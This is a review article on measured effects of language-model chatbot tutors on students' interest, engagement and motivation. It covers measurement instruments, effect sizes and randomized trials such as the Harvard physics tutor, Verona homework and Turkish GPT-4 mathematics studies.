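# Measured effects of language-model tutors on student interest, engagement and motivation

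## What interest, engagement and motivation mean, and how studies measure them

A language-model tutor is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and helps a student learn. Some are general chatbots, and others are versions that teachers, researchers or companies have adapted for teaching. Since 2023 researchers have studied these tutors in classrooms, online courses and laboratories, measuring how much students want to learn and how much work they do, as well as how they score. Most of the tutors ran on models from 2023 to 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

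Some researchers report that students engage more with language-model tutors, others report less effort or lower participation, and critics argue that most of the comparisons cannot establish either effect. The results conflict partly because researchers use the same words for different things. "Engagement" can mean a rating that a student gives a minute after a session or homework that she hands in two weeks later, and "motivation" can mean wanting to use the chatbot, do the exercise or study the whole subject.

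### Interest

Psychologists use the word "interest" for two things. Situational interest is attention and liking aroused by a particular task or setting, such as a chemistry demonstration in class, and it may fade when the setting changes. Individual interest, which some writers call personal interest, is a lasting inclination to return to a subject without prompting, as when a pupil reads about chemistry in the holidays.

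The best-known account of how one grows into the other comes from Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*. Their phases are triggered situational interest, maintained situational interest, emerging individual interest and well-developed individual interest. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, describe what happens in each:

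1. Something novel, surprising or incongruous catches a student's attention. The feeling need not be pleasant, since confusion or even shock can do it, and a teacher or a better-informed classmate often supplies the trigger.
2. The student meets the material repeatedly and starts to connect it with her own goals and experience. Interest either takes hold here or dies away, and tasks that are hard but manageable help it along.
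3. She begins to ask her own "how" and "why" questions, looks for books or websites, and gives the topic some of her free time. The interest is still fragile, and a serious obstacle can make it falter.
4. The interest becomes part of how she sees herself. She sets long-term goals, keeps going through difficulty and may choose a career or a serious hobby by it.

Progress through the phases can stall or reverse. Even a person with a well-developed interest needs some trigger, such as a new piece of information, to feel it at a given moment. Hidi and Renninger (2026), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, returned to their model after twenty years and described interest as malleable and its fluctuations as normal. A student's reaction to a single session is therefore weak evidence of their individual interest. *Interest development* (2017) noted that the model had only limited empirical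 support at the time. Its first study followed 187 primary school science pupils to test whether repeatedly arousing situational interest changes the growth of individual interest, and the paper concludes that it does. If that holds for chatbots, repeated sessions that arouse students' interest could help their individual interest grow.

Yan and colleagues define curiosity, which is closely related to interest, as the wish to close a particular gap in one's knowledge. Curiosity weakens once the gap closes, whereas interest keeps a person exploring after the first answer. This difference matters for a tool whose main job is answering questions. They think repeated questions and answers can still build a lasting interest, provided the student values the information and feels able to get it.

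The timing of a measurement can also affect its result. *Behind the times*, a history of motivation research in problem-based learning, describes work by Rotgans and Schmidt, who measured students' situational interest at several points in a lesson. Interest rose when students first met a problem and fell as they learned more about it, so a questionnaire halfway through would have produced a different result from one at the end.

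### Motivation

In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, Ryan and Deci (2020) call motivation intrinsic when people do an activity for its own interest and enjoyment, and extrinsic when they do it for any other reason. Extrinsic reasons vary widely. A student may do calculus problems because there is a test on Friday (external regulation), because she would be ashamed to fail (introjected regulation), because she accepts that engineers need calculus (identified regulation), or because the work fits her wider values and sense of who she is (integrated regulation). Ryan and Deci count the last two as autonomous because she does the problems willingly, even if she never enjoys them. A tutor could therefore make a student more willing to work without making the work more enjoyable.

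Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory ties good motivation to three psychological needs. Autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in what one does, competence is the feeling that one can succeed and grow, and relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection. According to the theory, motivation grows stronger under conditions that meet these needs and weaker under conditions that frustrate them.

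The classroom research behind the theory includes a study by Reeve and Jang, cited by Ryan and Deci, of how teachers' behavior relates to their students' reported motivation. Students reported more autonomous motivation when teachers listened, left time for independent work and gave hints to those who were stuck, and less when teachers told them the answers or issued directives. These findings are correlations and concern human teachers, but they give a reason to expect that a chatbot that gives hints will affect motivation differently from one that gives answers. Ryan and Deci also report that intrinsic motivation for schoolwork tends to decline over the school years. A tutor that only kept motivation level over a long enough trial might therefore be helping, but the trial would need a comparison group to show it.

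### Engagement

Engagement is involvement in learning. *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) is the source of the usual division into three types. Behavioural engagement is what students do, such as turning up, finishing the work, persisting and asking questions. Emotional engagement is what they feel, including interest, boredom, happiness and anxiety. Cognitive engagement is the thought they put in, such as planning, checking their own understanding and making the effort to grasp difficult ideas. Each type varies in degree. For example, cognitive engagement ranges from simple memorization to strategies that produce deep understanding.

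Researchers classify effort as both behaviour and cognition. Fredricks and colleagues want to distinguish effort that simply gets the work done from effort to master the material. A student using a chatbot could easily hand in every assignment while thinking less about each. They also observe that surveys often leave unclear whether a student's positive feelings are about the content, the teacher or her friends. A chatbot adds another possibility, since a student can enjoy using the tool without caring more about the subject.

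### The instruments

The questionnaire that comes up most directly in connection with intrinsic motivation is the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, or IMI. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022) contains 45 statements in seven scales, all about an activity the person has just done, and researchers pick the scales they need. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, used four of them in a laboratory trial of ChatGPT with 117 university students:

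| Scale | Sample statement | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Interest/enjoyment | "This activity was fun to do." | Intrinsic motivation for the task |
| Perceived competence | "I think I am pretty good at this activity." | A feeling that should go with higher intrinsic motivation |
| Effort/importance | "I put a lot of effort into this." | How hard students believe they tried |
| Pressure/tension | "I felt very tense while doing this activity." | A feeling that should go with lower intrinsic motivation |

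Only the interest/enjoyment scale of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory measures intrinsic motivation itself. In the standard version, students rate each statement from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). To score a negative statement, the researcher subtracts the answer from 8, so a 2 for "I thought this was a boring activity" becomes a 6. The scale score is the average of its items. Researchers may reword statements to fit the task, for example by replacing "this activity" with "these puzzles". The score applies only to that task, and EdInstruments' *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory*, an entry in a catalogue of education measures, warns against reading it as an enduring level of motivation.

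The Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire (MSLQ) is longer, and most of it is about a course. It has 81 items and takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to EdInstruments' *Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire (MSLQ)*. It covers motives, such as how much students value the material, and study habits, such as how they manage their time and keep up their effort. In one item, students rate how much they prefer challenging material that lets them learn new things. Few trials can spare half an hour for the questionnaire, and researchers often use only part of it. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, adapted MSLQ items into a five-point scale of attitude and motivation for a trial in Belgian secondary schools. The control group averaged 2.87 before the lessons began. Students answered both before and after the lessons, so the trial could measure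 how their scores changed.

Other researchers write one or two questions of their own. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) tested a system that rewrites lecture material around each student's interests. After one 45-minute session, 40 university students rated statements on a seven-point scale, including "The platform effectively motivated me to continue learning." This kind of item measures students' opinion of the platform at the end of the session. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the enthusiasm they found could be a novelty effect, a rise in interest or use that fades as students get used to a new tool.

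Platform logs record what students do without relying on anyone's opinion. Fan and colleagues collected page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, then sorted them into kinds of activity. For instance, when a student opened the marking rubric and scrolled through it, the researchers labelled this "orientation", reasoning that she was working out what the task required. Such labels allow logs to be used as a measure of cognitive engagement, but they are inferences about thinking based on recorded behaviour.

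Attendance and completion are the simplest measures. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) offered a GPT-4 chat tool to students in a free online programming course. They tracked who attended the weekly class sections, who solved every problem in a week's homework, and who took an optional four-hour exam. Taking the exam is the best measure of motivation of the three, because students could earn the course certificate without it. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte measured engagement by completion of a learning module.

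### Tutors, comparisons and effects

The tutors in these studies fall roughly into three kinds. A general chatbot gives unrestricted help, including full answers on request. A tutor with guardrails has instructions or software limits that make it give hints or ask questions instead. A third kind draws on the materials of a particular course. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte compared a chatbot that covered general principles of taxation with one built around the Belgian tax code and the Flemish curriculum. They compared both chatbots with ordinary course materials too. The second chatbot also adapted to each student's responses, so it differed from the first in two ways.

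Real tutors combine features of these kinds, so what a tutor did is a better guide to its kind than its makers' description. Nie and colleagues call their tool generic, yet they wrote its prompts to discourage requests for direct solutions. Fan and colleagues provided a version of ChatGPT that would discuss only the set task and would give advice on an essay but not write one.

A tutor's measured effect on motivation depends on what it is compared with as well as on the tutor itself. Fan and colleagues had four groups revise an essay: one with ChatGPT, one with a human writing expert, one with automated checklist tools and one with no extra help. If the ChatGPT group were described as "more motivated", the comparison could be with any one of the other three groups.

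The stronger studies randomly assign students to receive a tutor or go without one. If students chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might choose differently from the rest, and any later gap between the groups could reflect differences that existed before the study. Random assignment balances the groups except for chance differences, which tend to shrink as the groups get larger. Nie and colleagues randomly assigned 3,581 active students to receive the tool and 2,250 to go without it, and the average age was 31.4 in both groups.

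To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out individual scores are. Hedges' g and Cohen's d are versions of this ratio. On the IMI's interest/enjoyment scale, Fan and colleagues found an average of 3.51 in the ChatGPT group and 3.29 in the group without help. Dividing the difference of 0.22 by the pooled SD of about 0.66 gives an effect of roughly 0.34 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ChatGPT user enjoyed the task more than about 63 per cent of the students without help. But these two groups held only 62 students, so a gap of 0.34 SD could easily be chance, and the differences in enjoyment across all four groups were not statistically significant.

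Many students who are offered a tutor never use it. In Nie and colleagues' course, only 510 of the 3,581 students with access to the GPT-4 tool (14.2 per cent) used it before the exam. An intent-to-treat effect is the effect of being offered a tutor, measured over everyone who got the offer, whether or not they used it. Here, 44.1 per cent of students with the offer sat the exam, against 48.4 per cent of those without it, an intent-to-treat effect of −4.3 percentage points. Counting only the students who used the tool would make it appear to raise exam participation, because 62.4 per cent of them sat the exam. But these students chose to use it, and may well have been more committed from the start.

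The intent-to-treat estimate measures the effect of offering a tutor, which is what a school needs to know when deciding whether to provide one. It includes any effect of the announcement, here an email and an introductory text about the tool's benefits and risks. It does not measure the effect on the students who used the tutor. If 14 per cent of a class gained half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, the intent-to-treat effect would be only 0.07 standard deviations. Estimating the effect on users requires further assumptions about how they differ from other students.

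### Cultivation

The strongest claim a study of this kind could support is cultivation, meaning that a tutor brought about interest or motivation that persists without the tutor. In Hidi and Renninger's terms, the tutor would have to move students from situational to individual interest. A high enjoyment score after a session supports the smaller claim that students liked the session. A rise in completed homework supports the claim that they did more while they had the tutor.

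To show that a tutor cultivates interest, a study would have to compare randomly assigned groups on their interest in the subject after the tutor and its novelty were gone. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte tested their students after two months on what they remembered about taxes. A study of cultivation would also check, after the same delay, whether those students still wanted to know more and whether any had looked for information without being told to.

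## The case that chatbot tutors raise interest and engagement

Supporters of language-model tutors usually claim that a well-designed tutor makes students more willing to start work and keep at it, because it gives every student the individual help that a teacher with a full classroom can give only to a few. They seldom claim that it cultivates interest. Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, led the best-known trial in favour of this view. In the Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025), Miller credits individual feedback, the freedom to work at one's own pace, and the chance to ask any number of questions "without fear of being judged". Other researchers add that a language model can rewrite a lesson around what a student already likes.

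### How a tutor might raise motivation

A student with only a worksheet who gets stuck on a physics problem at nine in the evening has to wait until the next class to find out where she went wrong, and by then she may have given up. A chatbot can point to the faulty step within seconds, so she can retry it while she still remembers her reasoning. Getting it right shows her that she can do this kind of problem, which helps meet the need that Ryan and Deci call competence. The next problem then looks less forbidding, so she attempts it, and the extra practice makes her better at physics. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* cites a study that supports the middle of this sequence. Explanations from a custom chatbot in mathematics and physics raised sixth-grade pupils' situational interest and their self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they could succeed at the work.

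Pace matters because a whole class has to move at the same one. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller observes that students with a strong background are sometimes bored in class while others struggle to keep up. A student alone with a tutor can skip what she already knows and work on the rest. She also gains some autonomy because she decides what to ask and how long to spend, although someone else still chooses the topic and the deadline.

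Students may stay quiet in a lecture hall because asking a question shows everyone what they have not understood. A private chat has no audience, which protects their sense of competence, but it does little for relatedness, and working alone at home could even reduce it. Some evidence suggests that students don't mind. In *A Quasi-experimental Study of Conversational AI-supported Engagement in Large CS Courses* (2025), computer science students rated discussing a reading with an AI tool as more engaging than discussing one with a classmate, and they scored higher on a multiple-choice test afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the two activities may explain part of the gap.

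The argument for fitting material to a student's interests starts from Hidi and Renninger's first phase, in which something has to catch the student's attention. An example about her own hobby is more likely to do that than one written for everybody. If she picks the hobby herself, she also has some ownership of the lesson, which supports autonomy. Teachers have long known this, but few have time to write a different worksheet for each student. Kestin doubts this part of the case. He told The Hechinger Report that current AI is poor at anything that requires knowing a lot about a person, including which explanatory metaphor might work for them. He thinks it is better at introducing new material, which requires little context.

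If the whole account is right, students with a chatbot tutor should report more interest and do more work, and both effects should last after students get used to the tutor.

### Lessons and homework with a tutor

Kestin, Miller and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2023, in an introductory physics course for life-science students, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Their tutor, PS2 Pal, used OpenAI's GPT. The researchers gave it full worked solutions but told it to keep its replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem first. Its instructions still let it give the answer to a student who demanded it.

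The trial covered 194 students and two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups; one took the first lesson at home with the tutor while the other took it in class, and they swapped the following week. In this crossover design every student rates both kinds of lesson, so a student who loves physics raises both averages and does not distort the comparison. The class was also a demanding comparison, because Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback and short explanations.

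After each lesson, students rated four statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). There was one each for engagement, motivation, enjoyment and growth mindset (the belief that effort can make one better at physics). According to Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, the engagement statement was "I felt engaged" with the AI or in the lecture, and the motivation statement was "I felt motivated when working on a difficult question." Shimabukuro (2025), in a review written with the help of the chatbot Claude, reports that engagement averaged 4.1 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, while motivation averaged 3.4 with the tutor and 3.1 in class. Enjoyment ratings were about the same in both settings.

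These differences are modest. The learning gain roughly doubled but engagement did not, so *Harvard Gazette*'s headline, "Engagement doubled", is wrong. According to Liang, whose company develops AI tutors, students started from 2.75 out of 6 and reached a median of 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. A lecturer's review, *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), puts the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations after adjusting for earlier test scores and physics background.

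Harvard's students felt more absorbed and more willing to tackle a hard question, but they did not enjoy the session more. That result deserves more attention than it has had, because enjoyment comes closest of the four ratings to intrinsic motivation. A single statement is also an unreliable measure, because students may interpret "engaged" differently, and some may take it to mean "busy".

Each student had only one lesson with the tutor, at a time when chatbots of this kind were new to most people. The researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial did not test whether students would have opened PS2 Pal on their own, a doubt The Hechinger Report raises. The tutored lesson also differed from the class in that students worked alone, at home, at their own speed and with a new tool. Miller contrasts the tutor with classes in which students are "mostly just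 passively sitting and listening", but the class in her own trial used active learning. Her explanation may still be right, but the ratings don't distinguish the effects of pace and privacy from the effect of novelty.

*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) describes a longer trial, on homework, with one English teacher and 76 students in four classes at a technical high school in Verona. The researchers randomly assigned students within each class. For eight weeks, 39 students typed answers to ordinary exercises on a website, and 37 covered the same exercises in conversation with GPT-4. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask at least ten questions per exercise, one at a time, and never to reveal an answer, but it revealed answers in 365 of 1,549 questions.

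Each week the students rated their homework on a six-point scale. The table gives the tutor group's advantage and the probability of a gap at least that large if the tutor had no effect.

| What students rated | Advantage (SD) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The homework was interesting or stimulating | 0.59 | 0.011 |
| They had enough support and resources | 0.59 | 0.015 |
| The homework improved their practical English | 0.36 | 0.125 |
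| The exercise improved their grasp of the topic | 0.28 | 0.234 |

Only the top two differences are statistically significant. Both fit the proposed mechanism well, since quick help should make students feel better supported and less bored. Vanzo and colleagues also looked for a novelty effect and found no significant fall in the ratings over the weekly units. They concede that this doesn't rule one out, and a gradual decline would be easy to miss in groups of fewer than forty.

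The before-and-after questionnaire came closer to measuring lasting interest, and its results are less encouraging. It had 22 statements about English, English homework and English lessons, including "The contents of the English program do not interest me." After correcting for the number of statements tested, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. The tutor group's opinions of homework improved more on every homework question, so a small effect remains possible. The study therefore provides evidence that students found the tutored homework more interesting, but no comparable evidence that they became more interested in English.

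At the end of the study, 32 of the 35 tutored students who answered said they wanted to keep the tutor, and the three who declined were all in their last year of school. Vanzo and colleagues treat this as one of their most important findings. But they did not ask the control group a similar question about its own homework format, so it is unclear how much of the enthusiasm came from the tutor and how much from politeness or a dislike of change.

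The students' behavior is harder to interpret than their self-reports. The tutor seems to have changed how they did their homework more than how often they did it. Students had no minimum amount of homework to complete, so they were free to do more if the tutor engaged them. Yet the website logged 292 assignments from the control group and 292 chats from the tutor group, almost the same number per student. The tutored students did type more, with a median of 143 words per chat against 74 per ordinary assignment, but some of that difference came from the format, because a conversation with ten questions takes more words than a worksheet.

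The learning results were mixed. Across all students, the tutor group's advantage was 0.25 SD and not significant. Among third-year students, who practised grammar, the tutor group gained 0.60 SD more than their classmates. Among fifth-year students, who wrote short answers on history and literature, the tutor group gained nothing extra on the multiple-choice test. The third-year result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.044), which counts only differences in the direction the researchers hoped for. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

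The trial's design also gave the tutor an advantage. Homework at this school normally got superficial marking or none, so the trial compared feedback with almost no feedback. The result supports the idea that prompt feedback makes homework more interesting, but a teacher with time to mark, or older software that checks answers, might have had a similar effect.

*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which both groups got feedback and only its source differed. Students viewed the AI feedback more favorably than educators' feedback and learned equally well from both. Those with AI feedback spent longer on the exercises, a median of 25.4 minutes compared with 21.1, but the groups did not differ significantly in the total number of times they submitted or revised an answer. On multiple-choice questions,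 students with educators' feedback made more attempts, which the paper attributes to trial and error. More attempts or more time therefore do not always mean better engagement.

### Lessons fitted to students' interests

Several researchers have tested personalization more directly by having a language model write examples based on a student's interests. Most of their systems are more like adaptive textbooks than conversational tutors, but they isolate one of the proposed mechanisms.

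In *Putting Things into Context* (2024), Leong, Pataranutaporn and colleagues taught 272 people difficult English words online. Everyone saw each word with a definition and an example. One group's examples were sentences from existing books or articles. People in the other two groups typed in a topic, and a language model wrote an example about it, which was a sentence for one group and a short story for the other. People who received personalized examples reported higher intrinsic motivation but did no better on the vocabulary quiz, either immediately or a week later.

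The result supports the claim that personalization makes a learning task more appealing, but it is less clear which part of the personalization was responsible. Only people in the personalized groups chose a topic, so the pleasure of choosing, or curiosity about what the model would write, could have raised their ratings even if the text itself had no effect. The follow-up a week later included only the quiz, so it did not measure whether the extra motivation lasted.

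Lim and colleagues tested a system that asks students about their hobbies and works the answers into a lecture without telling them. For a pianist, it compared training a neural network to practising a piece. In a one-session trial, the researchers randomly assigned 20 students to the personalized version and 20 to the standard one. The personalized group scored higher on a knowledge test and on a scale of engagement and motivation. Students in the standard group often called their material "dry" or "generic". In a separate comparison, teaching experts saw less benefit from personalizing a course on artificial intelligence, and the researchers suspect that its original lectures were already full of lively examples. If so, personalization helps partly by enlivening dull material, and a better-written lecture might work as well.

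*Generative AI in the Classroom* (2025) studied 114 primary school pupils in Germany during their regular mathematics lessons. Pupils received personalized versions of the learning material, the practice tasks, both or neither. Those with material and tasks personalized by GPT-4 reported more interest and intrinsic motivation, and performed better, than those with standard ones. This is probably the best support for the personalization argument, because the pupils were learning required content in their usual setting.

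A boy who enjoys a fractions problem about football may be enjoying the football rather than the fractions. The paper describes the effect as situational interest, triggered by interests from outside school. It would grow into an individual interest in mathematics only if he stayed curious about fractions once the problems were no longer about football. Personalization can also fail to improve learning. Leong and colleagues cite an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people learned less from automatically personalized flashcards than from cards that other people had written.

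### Interest in a whole course

The studies so far mostly measured students' responses to a session, a week's homework or a piece of material. *Interact more, learn more?*, a randomized trial in an introductory university marketing course, measured interest in the course itself. Its tutor used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the language model answers from them. The researchers found no significant difference in course interest, self-efficacy or performance between students who had this tutor and students who had conventional teaching alone.

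This result counts against the case, because the trial measured two links in the proposed chain, competence beliefs and interest, and neither changed. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long randomized experiment with about 450 undergraduates, which also used a retrieval-based tutor and found no significant effect on interest, self-efficacy, engagement or achievement. The two null results should not count as independent, because their tutors and outcomes are so alike that they may come from the same project, and *GenAI tutors in higher education* describes another marketing-course experiment as part of a series.

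One possible reason for the difference from the positive studies is statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect. If 450 students are split evenly into two groups and all of them answer, a trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.26 SD. It would very probably detect an effect as large as the 0.59 SD in Verona, but it would miss an effect of 0.1 SD about four times in five. A null result from such a trial is therefore good evidence against a large rise in course interest but poor evidence against a small one.

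Low statistical power is also a reason to doubt the positive results. With 76 students, a trial needs a true difference of roughly 0.64 SD to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Significant effects in trials this small tend to be overestimates, because chance has often helped them reach significance. A repeat of the Verona study with a thousand students may well find a smaller effect.

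Another possible explanation is how much students used the tutor. Kestin and Miller's students used theirs in a scheduled, supervised session, and half the students in Verona were assigned to work with the tutor as their homework. Students can more easily ignore a chatbot offered alongside a course, and those who ignore it reduce its average effect.

The marketing researchers found that, within the tutor group, students who used the tutor often did not differ significantly from the rest in interest, self-efficacy or performance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more use would have helped, because students chose how much to use it. If those who were losing interest used it most, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Self-selection can also make a tutor look better than it is. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a set of trials in school science,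 each extra question that students answered on the platform was associated with 0.18 more marks on the final test. The paper does not call this a causal effect, since keener students may have answered more questions. Sebastian Gallegos avoided the problem in a field experiment with a course chatbot by randomizing encouragement to use it. Encouragement alone did not raise midterm results, but guidance on how to use the chatbot helped. He measured learning rather than interest, but his results suggest that more use is not enough by itself.

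A tutor can also plausibly affect some of these outcomes more than others. Students' ratings of a homework assignment depend heavily on the assignment. Interest in a marketing course depends on the lecturer, the timetable, the other students and whether the subject seems useful for a job, and a chatbot affects only a small part of that. On this reading, both sets of findings can be true, because tutors make particular tasks more interesting but barely change interest in the course.

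The largest trial so far fits this reading. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in applied science, technology and mathematics classes over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI aids, including tutors, coaching agents and simulations, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get them immediately or a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD. Engagement, measured from records such as attendance, homework completion and time spent online, changed by −0.07 SD (95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to 0.20), so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a small rise. Satisfaction in course evaluations did not change detectably either.

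Yet among students in the classes with AI who answered a survey, about 16 times as many said the aids had improved their experience as said they had worsened it. Li and colleagues found that these classes were not measurably more satisfied with the course than the other classes, which the survey alone would not have shown.

The rise in exam scores is also hard to reconcile with the idea that tutors work mainly by making students more eager to learn. Students learned more with no detectable increase in the work their instructors could see. Faster correction and better practice questions may have made each hour of study more productive. Students may also have worked harder outside class, which, as Li and colleagues point out, course records usually miss.

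## The case that ready answers reduce effort

Critics of chatbots in education worry that students will make less effort when they can simply ask for an answer. A student who solves a hard problem alone has to decide where to start, notice when an approach is failing, and check the result. With a chatbot, she can paste in the question, copy out the reply and still hand in good work. The critics argue that she would have learned from the steps she skipped, and that if she skips them often enough she may lose the habit of trying. Neither good marks on assisted work nor enjoyment of it counts against this argument, because a student can get good marks without doing these steps and may enjoy the work because it takes less effort.

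The objection is to ready answers more than to tutors. Alp Sungu of the Wharton School co-led a large trial in Turkey. In Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*, he sums up its finding by saying that students may use generative AI "as an answer machine". He and his colleagues still think well-designed AI tutors can help.

### Offloading and metacognitive laziness

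Cognitive offloading means shifting a mental task onto something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or one's own fingers. IE University's *The Student Brain in the Age of Generative AI* adds that a person who offloads keeps control of the goal and the final judgment. It contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's recent term for leaving the judgment to an AI as well. Offloading is often sensible, but it becomes a problem in education when a student hands over the task she was supposed to practise, as when she uses a calculator for the sums in an arithmetic lesson.

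Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, includes planning one's work, monitoring one's understanding and evaluating the result. Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive laziness" for a learner's dependence on AI to do this work, which leaves planning and checking poorly connected to the task itself. The term describes how a learner uses the tool, so it could apply even to a hard-working student.

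Planning less could also reduce students' motivation. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) uses self-determination theory to argue that a student who delegates planning and monitoring plays a smaller part in the work and has less control over it, which lowers her autonomy and therefore her intrinsic motivation. The paper cites a study in which undergraduates who often used chatbots to learn academic material reported less autonomy than those who rarely did. This fits the argument, but students who already felt less in charge of their studies may have turned to chatbots more often.

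How much this reduced effort matters depends on whether it spreads to other work. *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) contrasts a student who uses AI to get past one difficult problem with a student whose routine use leaves her generally unwilling to reflect in any of her courses. Such general unwillingness would be the opposite of cultivation, and showing it would take the same kind of evidence as showing cultivation. Most experiments so far have studied the first case, in which a student uses AI on a single difficult problem.

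### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the trial that Sungu was describing. In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students in grades nine to eleven took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions that covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with no help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to do well on both.

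The researchers assigned whole classes to three arms, which differed only in the help available during practice. The school had already placed students at random in ordinary classes but not in honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Arm | Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Course books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
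| GPT Base | A GPT-4 chat that does what the student asks | 13.7 points higher | 5.4 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | A GPT-4 chat that gives hints and withholds the full solution | 36.1 points higher | 0.4 points lower |

Students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the no-AI group during practice and 17 per cent lower (about 0.2 SD) in the exam. GPT Tutor had no statistically significant effect on exam scores. It was less likely than GPT Base to give away answers, but it was also more accurate, because its instructions contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

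An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, classifies each student's first message on each problem. In the first session with GPT Base, 38 per cent of these messages repeated the question, 29 per cent asked for the answer and 8 per cent asked for help. By the fourth session, requests for the answer had risen to 36 per cent. The most common message was "What is the answer?"

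Students with GPT Tutor began similarly, with 31 per cent of first messages repeating the question, but 27 per cent already contained an attempted answer. By the fourth session, attempted answers were the largest group, at 24 per cent, and only 13 per cent repeated the question. Compared with GPT Base students, who averaged 15.5 minutes per session in the chat, GPT Tutor students sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer.

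These messages are the trial's only direct evidence about effort. They leave little doubt that many students with GPT Base wanted the solution and made no attempt to work it out in the chat. But the no-AI group worked from books and notes, without laptops, so the trial has no comparable record of what they did. Some may have struggled productively with every problem, while others may have written nothing, which would fit the group's average practice score of 28. The logs therefore don't show how hard the students who asked for answers would have worked without a chatbot.

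Bastani and colleagues inferred from scores that students were copying GPT Base's answers. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, GPT Base answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Its mistakes could have misled students, which would explain the lower exam scores without any loss of effort. But the researchers found no significant evidence that students did worse on an exam problem when GPT Base had tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. They also found that its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high-school students who read a solution should catch an arithmetic error fairly easily.

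Copying is the most natural explanation for these results, but the same analysis leaves some doubt. For practice problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A chatbot that made fewer mistakes might have done less harm, or the same harm. This uncertainty still matters because current models make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics than GPT-4 did.

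A few measures cover all three arms, and none suggests that students with GPT Base had become less willing to work. They attended as often as the no-AI group. Students who had lost the will to try might also be expected to stop exams early, but when students estimated after each exam how long they had spent on it, the GPT Base group's answers differed from the no-AI group's by about 0.1 minutes. Students with GPT Tutor reported taking about a minute longer. These estimates are a crude measure of persistence because students chose from five-minute bands.

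Students also misjudged the chatbots' effect on them. Those with GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor rated their own performance higher than the no-AI group did, although they scored no better. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help than students who had never used the tool. Self-ratings like these are common in the research that favours tutors, but here they were a poor measure of learning. The survey did not measure whether students found mathematics more or less interesting, so the trial offers only indirect evidence about motivation.

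### Revising an essay with ChatGPT

Fan and colleagues recorded effort more closely in a laboratory trial run in the summer of 2023 and published in 2025. Students writing in English as a second language spent two hours reading source texts and drafting an essay on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it with help from ChatGPT, a human expert who answered by chat, or automated checklists, or with no help. The researchers had assigned these conditions at random. The table gives the students' ratings on the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory after the revision.

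| Scale | No support | ChatGPT | Human expert | Checklist | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest/enjoyment | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.59 | 3.60 | 0.358 |
| Perceived competence | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.83 | 2.98 | 0.716 |
| Effort/importance | 3.79 | 3.86 | 3.66 | 3.91 | 0.332 |
| Pressure/tension | 3.10 | 2.91 | 2.90 | 2.81 | 0.652 |

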